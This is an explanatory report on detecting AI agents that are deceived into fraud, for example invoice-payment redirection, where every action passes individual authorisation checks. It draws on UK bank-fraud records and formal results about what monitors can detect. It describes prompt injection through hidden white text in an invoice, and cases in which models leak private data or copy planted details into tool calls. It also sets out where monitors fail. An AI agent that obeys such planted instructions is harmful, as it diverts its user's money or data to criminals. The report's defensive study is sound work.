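# Detecting manipulated AI agents whose harmful actions are all individually authorized

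## Deceived agents, permitted actions and bank transfer scams: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to read email, edit files or pay invoices. Its user is the person or organisation that it acts for and that gave it its permissions. Much of the security around agents consists of checks on identity and permission, and those checks can all work correctly while the agent does harm. An outsider who cannot break into the agent's account may still be able to give the agent false information that leads it to take harmful actions. British banks have known about the human version of this problem for years. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades a customer to send the money themselves, so the payment passes the bank's identity checks because the real customer is making it.

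### One invoice

Arzu Abbasova describes a bank transfer scam that targets an AI agent in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent follows the instruction and transfers the money without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

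Suppose the invoice is for £640 and names a timber merchant the firm pays every month. The agent opens the inbox with its mail tool and gets the text of the invoice. A person looking at the invoice would see only a letterhead, a list of timber and a total. The text the agent receives also includes an instruction, in white type on a white background, to pay a different sort code and account number because the merchant has supposedly changed banks. The agent calls the payment tool with the merchant's name, the new numbers and the amount, £640.

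Four checks now run. The login check confirms that the agent is using its own valid credential. The tool check confirms that the payment tool is on the owner's approved list. The limit check confirms that £640 is under the £1,000 limit. The format check confirms that the sort code has six digits and the account number has eight. All four checks pass, correctly, because none of them tests whose account it is.

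An action like this one, which uses the right credentials and the right tool and stays within its limits, is a permitted action, meaning that it passes every rule that applies to it on its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows it. The £640 payment passes both checks. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the local decision on each action with a global policy, meaning what the user actually authorised for the whole episode. The payment fails this wider standard. The owner authorised payment of the timber merchant, but nobody recorded that in a form that software could apply to an account number.

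*PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes the agent as a loop. At step *t* the agent has a history *h<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*) of observations and actions. The language model proposes the next action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on that history, and other software runs it and returns the next observation, *o*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. The ordered record of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. In the invoice example, *o*<sub>1</sub> is the owner's standing instruction, *a*<sub>1</sub> opens the inbox, *o*<sub>2</sub> is the invoice with its hidden line of white text, *a*<sub>2</sub> is the payment, and *o*<sub>3</sub> is the confirmation. The model conditions on everything in the history, wherever it came from, so the fraudster's words in *o*<sub>2</sub> help determine *a*<sub>2</sub> along with the owner's words in *o*<sub>1</sub>.

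In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the screening software to approve it. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can prevent that attack with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C argues that language models can't separate the two, because they only predict what comes next in a run of text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

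A fraudster does not always need an injected command. The same invoice could falsely state, in ordinary visible type, that the merchant has new bank details. This kind of false statement also fools bookkeepers, and a filter that looks for injected commands would not detect it. The term "deceived agent" covers both cases and means an agent that pursues its user's task but acts on false information or instructions planted by someone else.

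### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory because it stored usage statistics there. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

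The customer had no right to access that file and never accessed it directly. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, with no way to keep the two apart. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions: a requester lacks the privilege to perform some operation on some resource, a deputy has that privilege, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy performs the operation as a result. All four hold when the requester is the fraudster, the deputy is the agent, and the operation is a payment from the firm's account.

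Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have had to hand over a capability for the billing file, and had none. Something similar would work for the timber merchant. If the agent could pay only by selecting a supplier's record that already contained the account number, numbers printed on an invoice would have no effect. But a firm takes on new suppliers, and it has to get each one's account number from somewhere before the first payment. David C relays another simple rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule, followed strictly, would stop the fraudster, but it would also stop the agent from paying invoices, since outsiders write all of them. He does not offer it as a cure. He argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy,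 but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so firms can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

A deceived agent differs from three related threats: stolen credentials, an agent that exceeds its permissions, and an agent with bad aims of its own. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It treats stolen credentials as a separate threat. A login check has a fair chance of catching a thief who acts in the agent's name, because software can tie a credential to the machine that should be using it. If software outside the model enforces the tool list and spending limit, these block an agent that exceeds its permissions, for instance by calling a tool outside its task. An agent with bad aims is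 harder to distinguish from a deceived one, since it too may use only permitted actions. However, its written reasoning might reveal a plan to do harm, whereas a deceived agent's reasoning can be entirely innocent, for example that the merchant has changed banks and the invoice is due, so it should be paid.

Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security, also built a broker that limits an agent's authority to what its current task requires. In their simulations, a compromised helper agent had access to an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions, which greatly reduces the damage it could do. But the broker would still allow the £640 invoice payment unless somebody had fixed the payee's account in advance, because the agent needs the authority to make such payments to do its job.

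### How APP fraud works

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, distinguishes unauthorised fraud from authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's authority, typically with stolen card details or passwords. In APP fraud, which accounted for £576.4 million of losses in 2025, the criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. According to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), newer scams increasingly blur this distinction because it is unclear when the victim loses control.

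UK Finance divides APP fraud into two types. In malicious redirection, the payer means to pay a legitimate payee and the criminal diverts the money. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the person the payer meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance is fake. The invoice example is a malicious redirection, and its exact human counterpart is the invoice and mandate scam. A criminal intercepts a firm's email or breaks into an email account, poses as a supplier and says its bank details have changed. The bookkeeper logs in from the usual computer, passes the usual security checks and enters the criminal's account number.

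Two payment firms handle the transfer, and each sees only part of it. The sending bank, which holds the victim's account, knows the customer's past payments, the amount and destination of this one, and how the customer responds to a warning. It usually does not see the email or hear the phone call that prompted the payment. The receiving bank holds the account the money goes to, often a mule account, which criminals use to receive stolen money or pass it on. It can notice when a previously quiet account starts taking in large sums from strangers and quickly sending them out, but it knows little about the senders or their reasons for paying.

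Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, found that since 2023 firms had mostly improved transaction monitoring, customer risk profiles and warnings on the sending side, and the detection of mules on the receiving side. Sharing data between the two sides in real time remained difficult, and most payments of this kind travel over Faster Payments, which moves money almost instantly. *Pay.UK discusses why data sharing is key* (2026) describes a planned exchange that would let both banks share information before a payment completes.

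The parts in the two kinds of deception line up as follows.

| | APP fraud | Deceived agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | The customer | The agent, and sometimes its user as well |
| How the deceiver gets through | Phone call, email, advert, false profile | Text in an email, document or web page that the agent reads |
| What passes the checks | A payment that the customer authorises | A permitted action |
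| Who watches | The sending bank and the receiving bank | A monitor; for payments, the banks too |
| What the watcher usually lacks | The conversation with the criminal | Facts from outside the agent's record |

A monitor here is any program, model or person that watches an agent and can raise an alarm or stop an action.

### Where the comparison is weak

David C advises firms to log the model's full input and output and its tool use. A firm that does so will have a record of the deceiver's message, including the hidden line. This gives the monitor a large advantage over a bank, which has no transcript of the call in which a man claiming to be a police officer told a pensioner to move her savings. But although the agent's record contains the claim that the merchant has changed banks, it may contain nothing about whether that is true.

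A firm can also copy an agent and run it again, which a bank cannot do with a customer. If the agent gets the same invoice without the white text and now pays the old account, the white text was probably the cause. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one pair of runs may differ by chance, so a firm would need several pairs. Pandey and colleagues show that comparing separate runs can expose violations that no single run reveals, though none of the six agent guardrails they surveyed makes such comparisons. Copying also helps attackers. David C expects that they will have to hone their attacks, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. But an attacker who can obtain the same model can hone an attack in private, and an invoice that works on one firm's agent may work on many others.

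Agents can also make payments quickly enough to spend a large sum before anyone notices. An agent with a limit of £1,000 per invoice can pay eleven invoices of £900 within a minute, a total of £9,900, without breaching the limit. Surapani and colleagues count bounds on such totals among the main unsolved problems of agent authorization. Banks rely heavily on friction, meaning anything that deliberately slows or interrupts an action, such as a warning, a question or a delay. Friction is useful partly because it may make a frightened or infatuated person think again. Staff who phone customers during a scam described this to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell". Delaying an agent helps only if someone uses the time to find out something new, because otherwise the agent just reads the same invoice later.

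The last difference is that a fraudster can deceive both the agent and its owner. Suppose the monitor stops the payment and refers it to the owner, who opens the email, sees a familiar letterhead and a plausible note about new bank details, and approves. An assistant can also pass a deception on to its user. RUSI recounts that after the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in 2026, fraudsters set up copycat shops, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. Customers who trusted the assistant may have been more inclined to trust those shops. Asking the user to approve is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. When both the agent and the user are deceived, it is also legally unclear who should bear the loss.

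### Levels of monitoring

Monitors differ in what they examine. Single-action monitoring judges each action alone, as the four checks on the £640 payment did. Trajectory-level monitoring judges the whole sequence. It could detect that the account number in *a*<sub>2</sub> appears in the history only in *o*<sub>2</sub>, an email from outside, and in text no human reader would see. Intent-level monitoring judges whether an action serves what the user wanted, which is a separate question from what the agent is trying to achieve.

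In practice these levels overlap, because how much of the record a monitor reads and what standard it applies are separate choices. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that judges intent one action at a time. Before the agent starts, and so before it has read anything a fraudster wrote, a language model turns the user's request into a set of rules for that task. Software then tests every tool call against those rules. Much depends on how the request is worded. "Pay our existing suppliers at the details on file" gives grounds for refusing the new account, but "pay invoices under £1,000" does not. *StepGuard* (2026) combines the levels differently. Its instructions for judging a whole trajectory include asking whether the work serves a legitimate user goal or originates in an injected command or unreliable information.

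Two figures describe how well any of these monitors performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A monitor that flagged every payment would have a perfect detection rate but would be useless, because it would also flag every harmless payment.

All three levels share a limitation. A monitor may read the whole trajectory and know exactly what the owner wanted, but still have no source except the fraudster for the timber merchant's bank details. An independent check uses information that the deceiver did not supply. The consumer group Which? advises people to verify a claim directly with the organisation, using contact details they already trust. Confirmation of Payee, the name check that British banks run, is a partial check of this kind. It compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving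 account. If the agent enters the merchant's name and the account belongs to a mule, the check may reveal the mismatch. But if the hidden text also supplies a new name, such as that of a company that now "handles our billing", the check compares two pieces of the fraudster's information and may pass. The firm's own ledger is a better source because it holds the account number the firm paid last month. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so a different number doesn't prove fraud, but the firm can check by calling the merchant on the number from an old contract instead of the one on the invoice.

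## Formal results: what a record of permitted actions can and cannot reveal

Two formal arguments give precise limits on what a monitor can detect from the agent's record alone. The two-worlds argument concerns facts missing from the record, such as who owns a bank account. A theorem by Pandey and colleagues concerns how the agent would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. Both imply that a monitor confined to one trajectory must miss certain violations, but they rest on different assumptions and call for different remedies.

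### Two worlds with the same record

In one version of the £640 invoice, a visible line announces the new bank details. Suppose the payment tool doesn't check the payee's name. The line could be true and written by the merchant's bookkeeper, or a criminal could have broken into the merchant's mailbox, copied last month's email and inserted the details of a mule account. In both cases the agent opens the inbox, reads the line, pays £640 to the new account and gets a confirmation. The account numbers may differ, but both would be unfamiliar to a monitor with no list of accounts.

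Write *r* for a record and *m*(*r*) for the probability that a monitor raises an alarm when it reads *r*. For a monitor with fixed rules *m*(*r*) is always 0 or 1, while for a language model it may lie in between. Then, for cases of this kind,

detection rate = Σ<sub>r</sub> *m*(*r*) · P(*r* | fraud)

false-alarm rate = Σ<sub>r</sub> *m*(*r*) · P(*r* | honest change)

If the two worlds produce each record with the same probability, the sums are equal term by term, whatever *m* is. A monitor that stops 90% of these frauds also stops 90% of the honest changes of bank. Replacing the monitor with a more capable model changes *m* and may change both rates, but the rates remain equal.

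Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a version of this for agents that run unattended through many rounds of work. Their monitor sees the full record of each round, including any memory the agent recalls, while the attack arrives in fragments spread over several rounds. If everything the monitor sees has the same joint distribution under the attack and under some harmless process, its detection rate over the whole episode equals its false-alarm rate. They also prove that if evidence from outside that view always differs between the two cases, a monitor that checks it can reach a detection rate of 1 with a false-alarm rate of 0. Storing the same observations for longer doesn't count as outside evidence. The first result doesn't establish that any particular attack is indistinguishable from harmless work, so that assumption has to be defended case by case.

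### What moves the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a record compares how probable it is under fraud and under an honest change:

Λ(*r*) = P(*r* | fraud) / P(*r* | honest change)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud after reading the record are the prior odds multiplied by Λ(*r*). In the two worlds above, Λ(*r*) = 1, so reading the record does not change the prior odds, which are set by how common such frauds are.

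A fraudster's mistakes change the ratio. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of fraudulent emails announcing new bank details come from a misspelt address and only 0.1% of honest ones do. A misspelt address then gives a ratio of 0.2/0.001 = 200, which is strong evidence of fraud. A correct address gives a ratio of 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8, which is very weak evidence of honesty. White text on a white background is similar evidence to a misspelt address, because a real merchant has little reason to hide a change of bank from human readers. Monitors that look for such flaws can be well worth having, but they catch only the fraudsters who make mistakes.

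An independent check changes the likelihood ratio even when the deception is flawless. Suppose somebody calls the merchant on the number from an old contract, and the person who answers confirms the change in 99% of honest cases and 1% of fraudulent ones. A denial has a ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99, and a confirmation has a ratio of about 0.01. If the caller instead uses the number printed on the fraudulent invoice, the fraudster answers and confirms. A confirmation is then about equally likely whether the change is honest or fraudulent, so the ratio returns to roughly 1.

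Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states how much any monitor can gain from such differences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly lets through. For a monitor that reads one record it is at most

½ + ½ · TV(P<sub>0</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>)

Here P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> are the distributions of records in harmless and harmful cases, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible gap between a monitor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A monitor that alarms whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 reaches the bound. Xu notes that the inequality is classical. In the example of the misspelt address, TV is 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199, so the best possible balanced accuracy is about 60%, compared with 99% with the phone call alone.

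In practice, some frauds will be indistinguishable from honest changes and others will have flaws that a monitor could detect. If a share *q* of frauds is indistinguishable, and the monitor's false-alarm rate on honest changes is *f*, its overall detection rate cannot exceed *qf* + (1 − *q*). With *q* at 60% and *f* at 2%, a monitor that catches every flawed fraud still detects only about 41% of all frauds. Nobody has measured *q* for agents, and it presumably rises as fraudsters learn which flaws monitors look for.

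The argument leaves open one useful policy, in which a monitor holds every payment to an account the firm has never paid before. It will raise an alarm at every change of bank details, honest or fraudulent, but most of a small firm's invoices involve no such change, so its false-alarm rate over all payments may be low. The monitor still can't distinguish an honest change from a fraudulent one, but it holds the payment so that somebody can check.

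Language models are poor at recognizing when a record cannot settle the question. In Xu's experiments, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value that belongs either to that user or to another customer on the same server. Xu drew the values so that the two cases looked exactly alike. Nine models, none newer than the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did no better than chance at telling the cases apart, as the bound requires. When Xu offered an explicit "cannot verify" option, the only right answer, the models chose it 12.6% of the time on average. Otherwise they tended to favor one verdict. One model approved 98% of the leaks, and another blocked 81% of the harmless exchanges. Longer records did not help, since accuracy on a single record varied by less than one percentage point between sessions of 2 and 64 turns.

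Xu then supplied the missing fact, the value stored for that user. Six models averaged only 68.2% when given the stored value, and 100% when also given an explicit rule for comparing it with the value stated. In the timber merchant's case, the firm's ledger provides the stored value, and the result suggests that a monitor needs both the old account number and an instruction to compare it with the new one. That comparison doesn't need a language model. Models also often failed to use evidence that was already in the record. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%.

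*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested how much outside facts help detect violations when nobody is trying to deceive. In one of its 120 cases, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and nothing in the folder shows that one file is restricted to human resources. A filter that read only the visible content caught 122 of 304 violations. A checker with access to the organisation's records of people, files and permissions caught 267, and overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 93.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because the filter was a simple keyword matcher and the checker had complete records of a small invented company. The test also didn't include anyone corrupting those records, as a fraudster would try to do.

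### Permitted actions that break a policy together

Pandey and colleagues start from a different concern, that actions approved individually may together violate policy. They model an agent as a system that moves between states. Each action has a guard, a condition that must hold before the action can run, and a trajectory is locally authorized if every action's guard holds when that action is due to run. A compositional authorization failure is a finite trajectory, or a finite set of trajectories, that violates the global policy Φ even though every action is locally authorized.

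The policy has five parts, all of which must hold:

Φ = C<sub>1</sub> ∧ C<sub>2</sub> ∧ C<sub>3</sub> ∧ C<sub>4</sub> ∧ C<sub>5</sub>

C<sub>1</sub> (intent) requires actions to stay within the user's task. C<sub>2</sub> (purpose) requires the agent's disclosures to depend only on information its declared purpose entitles it to use. C<sub>3</sub> (provenance) restricts outputs derived from untrusted sources or other domains. C<sub>4</sub> (consent) limits disclosures, both individually and in total, to what the user agreed to. C<sub>5</sub> (delegation) requires revalidating delegated authority before the agent uses it.

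They then rank monitors by what each can observe. Splitting the five parts into finer cases gives eight classes of failure, and each step up the ranking makes one more class detectable.

| Monitor | What it can newly observe | Failure it newly covers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The bare action | None |
| P1 | An approximation of the user's intent | Actions outside the task |
| P2 | Information-flow labels and a purpose label | Purpose violations that show in the labels |
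| P3 | A graph of where data came from | Outputs that trace back to untrusted sources |
| P4 | The consent that applies to each action | A single disclosure beyond consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and its revalidation | Use of authority that nobody revalidated |
| P5+ | Running totals for intent and consent | Disclosures that exceed consent only in total |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
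| P7 | Other runs of the same agent | Purpose violations that appear only by comparison |

The paper acknowledges that the order of the middle steps depends on its own taxonomy. The gap between P6 and P7 comes from its main theorem, so it doesn't depend on the taxonomy.

Their example is a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the free and busy slots are the same, but that busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers eleven. Both times are free, and neither offer mentions the interview. But if the reason for the busy slot decides which time the assistant offers, someone who knows how the assistant chooses times could learn about the interview from its offers.

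To state the purpose condition, let low(*t*) be the ordinary inputs of a trajectory *t*, including its declared purpose. Let hi(*t*) be the sensitive context the agent could read, and obs(*t*) what it disclosed. A function *D* picks out the part of the sensitive context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the free and busy slots. A second function, α, picks out the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offered and to whom. A set *S* of trajectories satisfies the condition if, for every *t* and *t*′ in *S*,

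low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) together imply α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

Two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised view of the calendar must disclose the same thing. The scheduling assistant's two runs violate this condition because they have the same inputs and authorised view but disclose different things.

### Why one trajectory cannot violate the purpose condition

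A set containing any single trajectory *t* satisfies the purpose condition, because the only pair to test is *t* with itself, and α(obs(*t*)) equals α(obs(*t*)). This includes the trajectory in which the assistant steers around the interview. Suppose a monitor reads one trajectory at a time and never raises a false alarm, meaning that it never flags a trajectory that complies on its own. Since every trajectory complies on its own, the monitor can't flag any of them, so it detects no violation of the purpose condition.

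In computer security terms, the purpose condition is a hyperproperty, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced for conditions on sets of runs. An ordinary property, such as "never pay more than £1,000", classifies each run separately as good or bad. The purpose condition is specifically a 2-safety hyperproperty, because two finite runs are enough to show a violation. Pandey and colleagues do not claim these concepts as new. They apply them to the authorisation of agents and work out when the purpose condition constrains the agent. It does so only if the authorised view leaves the agent some choice. If the free and busy slots determined which time the assistant had to offer, any two runs with the same slots would offer the same time, and the condition would hold trivially.

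The theorem counts it as a false alarm when a monitor flags the run in which the assistant really did avoid ten o'clock because of the interview. Most people would call that a success, but nothing in that run taken alone breaks the rule, and a blameless assistant could have produced the same run. Xu warns that this logical result does not mean leaky and harmless agents produce records with identical distributions. An agent that leaks may also behave oddly in other ways, and a monitor that tolerates errors could detect this from single runs. The two-worlds argument does assume identical distributions, which lets it cover monitors that raise false alarms as well as those that don't.

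### What comparing runs can establish

The theorem does not apply to a P7 monitor, because the monitor can compare the two calendar runs. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same inputs, one differing pair proves the violation. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the sensible requirement is that, given the ordinary inputs and the authorised view, the distribution of what the agent discloses should not depend on the unauthorised reason.

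For any finite number of runs, there is a harmless agent and a leaky one whose behaviour is so similar that the sample cannot reliably separate them. Pandey and colleagues conclude that comparing runs removes the logical barrier but leaves a statistical one. According to Xu, detecting a difference of ε between the two distributions takes on the order of 1/ε² reruns in each condition, even when the agent has only two possible answers. If the interview changes the chance of offering ten o'clock by ten percentage points, detecting the change takes roughly a hundred runs per condition. Detecting a change of one percentage point takes roughly ten thousand.

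Counting how often paired runs disagree can fail to detect a difference between two conditions, even with a large sample. In an example from *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), an outcome has probability 0.5 in one condition and 0.6 in the other. Runs from different conditions disagree half the time, but so do two runs from the first condition. The auditor has to compare how often the outcome occurs in each condition.

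Comparing outputs also requires choosing which parts to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the field the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic, because harmless rewording also counted as a difference. Predicting the second run was not an adequate substitute for performing it. Models told to predict what the assistant would have answered in the other case, and to compare, scored 50.4%, against 90.0% with a real second run and the same rule.

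### The experiments behind the theorem

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the calendar runs one action at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight models never blocked an action in these runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 repetitions, and in 1 of 30 repetitions of a harmless control. All nine models blocked an openly suspicious step, an injected instruction to forward material to an outsider, in all 30 repetitions. When the models saw the two runs together, eight flagged the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 repetitions.

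The clear contrast was inevitable because the single-action judges never saw the second run. Llama's figure of 17 is more informative, since it indicates that a model may have the evidence and still miss the violation. The results table doesn't show how often the paired judges wrongly flagged harmless pairs. That omission matters because, according to the paper, the different offer in a similar test in a real agent framework could have been an innocent way of breaking a tie.

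In a separate experiment, a live agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it went over in 20, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that kept a running total and refused any action that would push it over the limit, the agent never went over, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never went over the limit, with or without a guard.

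This failure resembles eleven £900 invoices that each fall under a £1,000 limit. It lies entirely within one trajectory, at step P5+ of the ladder, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about purpose. It shows instead that a simple count can catch what a check on each action's purpose misses. However, the guard was given the limit, and in practice somebody has to write that limit down.

The researchers also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the violation that only shows up when episodes are compared. Across 80 episodes, they kept the free and busy slots fixed and varied the hidden reason. They found no leak, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The model also resisted an injected forwarding instruction in ten of ten trials and stayed within a narrow consent in ten of ten, but so few trials only rule out failure rates above 26%. An early analysis had reported a stable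 hidden signal in the scheduling test. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions and that their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ.

Those clean results don't mean the model is safe with private information in general. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a planted memo claiming that a user's age, gender, income and occupation were required for compliance. Most sessions also included a policy restricting the use of those details. The model copied at least one of them into a tool call in 18 of 24 sessions, which a monitor could see in a single trajectory. Dong and colleagues also ran matched sessions that differed only in the user's income, to test whether income influenced the output without appearing in it. They found no such influence in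 the two DeepSeek models they tested. The evidence so far that agents commit purely relational violations is thin, and weaker than the evidence that they commit visible ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

A monitor that reads one trajectory can detect seven of the eight classes of failure, provided it has the right labels and totals. The guarantees for rules that such a monitor can check can be very strong. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that tracks state as an agent works, with a machine-checked proof that its benchmark policy preserves seven safety conditions over every finite sequence of actions it allows. No language model acting as a monitor can offer that guarantee. The proof covers only the conditions somebody wrote, so a policy with no rule about account numbers does not protect the timber merchant.

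A monitor can enforce even the purpose condition if false alarms are acceptable. A crude monitor could block every disclosure once the agent has read something its purpose does not cover. It would stop the scheduling assistant's disclosure, but it would also block nearly every legitimate reply from an assistant that had opened the calendar. Pandey and colleagues also propose generating the reply from the free and busy slots alone. This requires no detection, because the agent can't reveal the reason for a busy slot if it never receives it.

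None of this resolves the invoice case. The fraudulent payment would most naturally fall under provenance in the five-part policy, and a P3 monitor could detect that the account number came from an outside email. But it would detect the same thing if the merchant really had changed banks. The monitor can enforce a rule against payments to account numbers supplied by email, but it can't determine whether a number is genuine.

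Comparing runs also fails here, because a rerun without the email would trace the new account to the email even if the merchant had sent it honestly. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in guards that measure which text influenced an action. They built 24 matched cases, such as a transfer to Alice in which the account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. Changing the source left the action and its authorisation the same, but it moved the influence score towards the region associated with attacks in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. At a threshold that flagged no authorised actions, the score caught 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

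Comparing more records may also help. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one trace at a time miss failures, such as coordinated misuse, that are visible only across many. If a fraudster sends the same account number to twenty firms in the names of twenty suppliers, a monitor that can read all twenty records has good grounds for suspicion. For any one firm, the other nineteen records are the outside evidence that the two-worlds argument requires. A fraudster can avoid this check by using a new mule account for each victim.

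### Security defined by context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, approach the problem through definitions. They hold that no action is secure or insecure in itself, only in relation to an execution context:

*C<sub>t</sub>* = (*p*, *Tr*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *M<sub>t</sub>*, *E<sub>t</sub>*, *S*<sub>auth,*t*</sub>, *G*)

The context contains the user's request, the trajectory so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside environment, the set of authenticated sources, and a graph showing where each source may send information. An action is secure when four properties hold. Task alignment requires the trajectory to serve the user's objective, and action alignment requires the individual action to serve it. Source authorization concerns whose instructions led to the action, and data isolation concerns whether information crossed a forbidden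 boundary.

The framework uses oracle functions to decide whether these properties hold. These functions stand for perfect judgments that real software can only approximate. One traces which inputs acted as instructions, and another traces where each input came from. Three more deal with objectives, including *H<sub>a</sub>*, which returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective. Monitors that judge intent are in effect attempts to approximate *H<sub>a</sub>*.

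One of their examples resembles the invoice case. A cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads an instruction on a recipe website to use the payment method ending in 9876, and it complies. The purchase still serves the user's objective, so both alignment properties hold, but Siu and colleagues class the action as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. Their combined definition gives a different result. Its source condition passes if the source is authenticated *or* if *H<sub>a</sub>* = 1, an exception meant to let agents follow recipes and other outside material that a user has pointed them to. The purchase has *H<sub>a</sub>* = 1, so it passes the source condition. The £640 payment would pass under the same exception, because the owner wanted the supplier's invoice paid.

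A stricter *H<sub>a</sub>* might return 0 when the money is going to a criminal, but it would need an input that shows who owns the account. Ownership is part of *E<sub>t</sub>*, the state of the environment, which the context includes but none of the oracle functions takes as an input. *H<sub>a</sub>* receives only the action, the trajectory and the objective, and these are the same in the two worlds of the invoice. The function that traces sources could separate the worlds if it could distinguish the merchant from a criminal writing from the merchant's mailbox, but that is what the firm is trying to determine.

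Siu and colleagues recognise a related gap in their treatment of sequences. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later make the folder readable by everyone. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Siu and colleagues write that detecting this requires reasoning about how *E<sub>t</sub>* changes over the whole sequence, which their property checks do not capture. A monitor that tracked the folder's contents and permissions could catch the exposure from the agent's own record, because the agent made both changes. The agent did not change the bank details, so the monitor has to get facts about them from another source.

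## Bank records: how much victim-authorised fraud is detected, and when

Banks have monitored customers' payments for scams for years, across hundreds of millions of transfers a month, and nobody has comparable experience monitoring AI agents. The banks' published records document victims' losses well, but they contain much less about how much fraud the banks stop and almost nothing about how many legitimate payments they delay.

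### Money lost and money saved

UK Finance put losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024. The number of cases rose 7% to 248,070. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million, and banks prevented another £1.68 billion, or about 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud.

There is no equivalent prevention figure for APP fraud. UK Finance's APP tables give cases, payments, losses and money returned to victims, and its count of confirmed cases excludes failed attempts. The closest figure comes from the Banking Protocol, a scheme in which branch staff call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. It saved customers £58.8 million in 2025. But branches account for only a small part of the year's APP losses (£35.8 million), and the scheme also covers other payment methods. In one case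 that UK Finance describes, a couple had already paid a roofing firm £16,000 by card when they came back to the bank for another £15,000.

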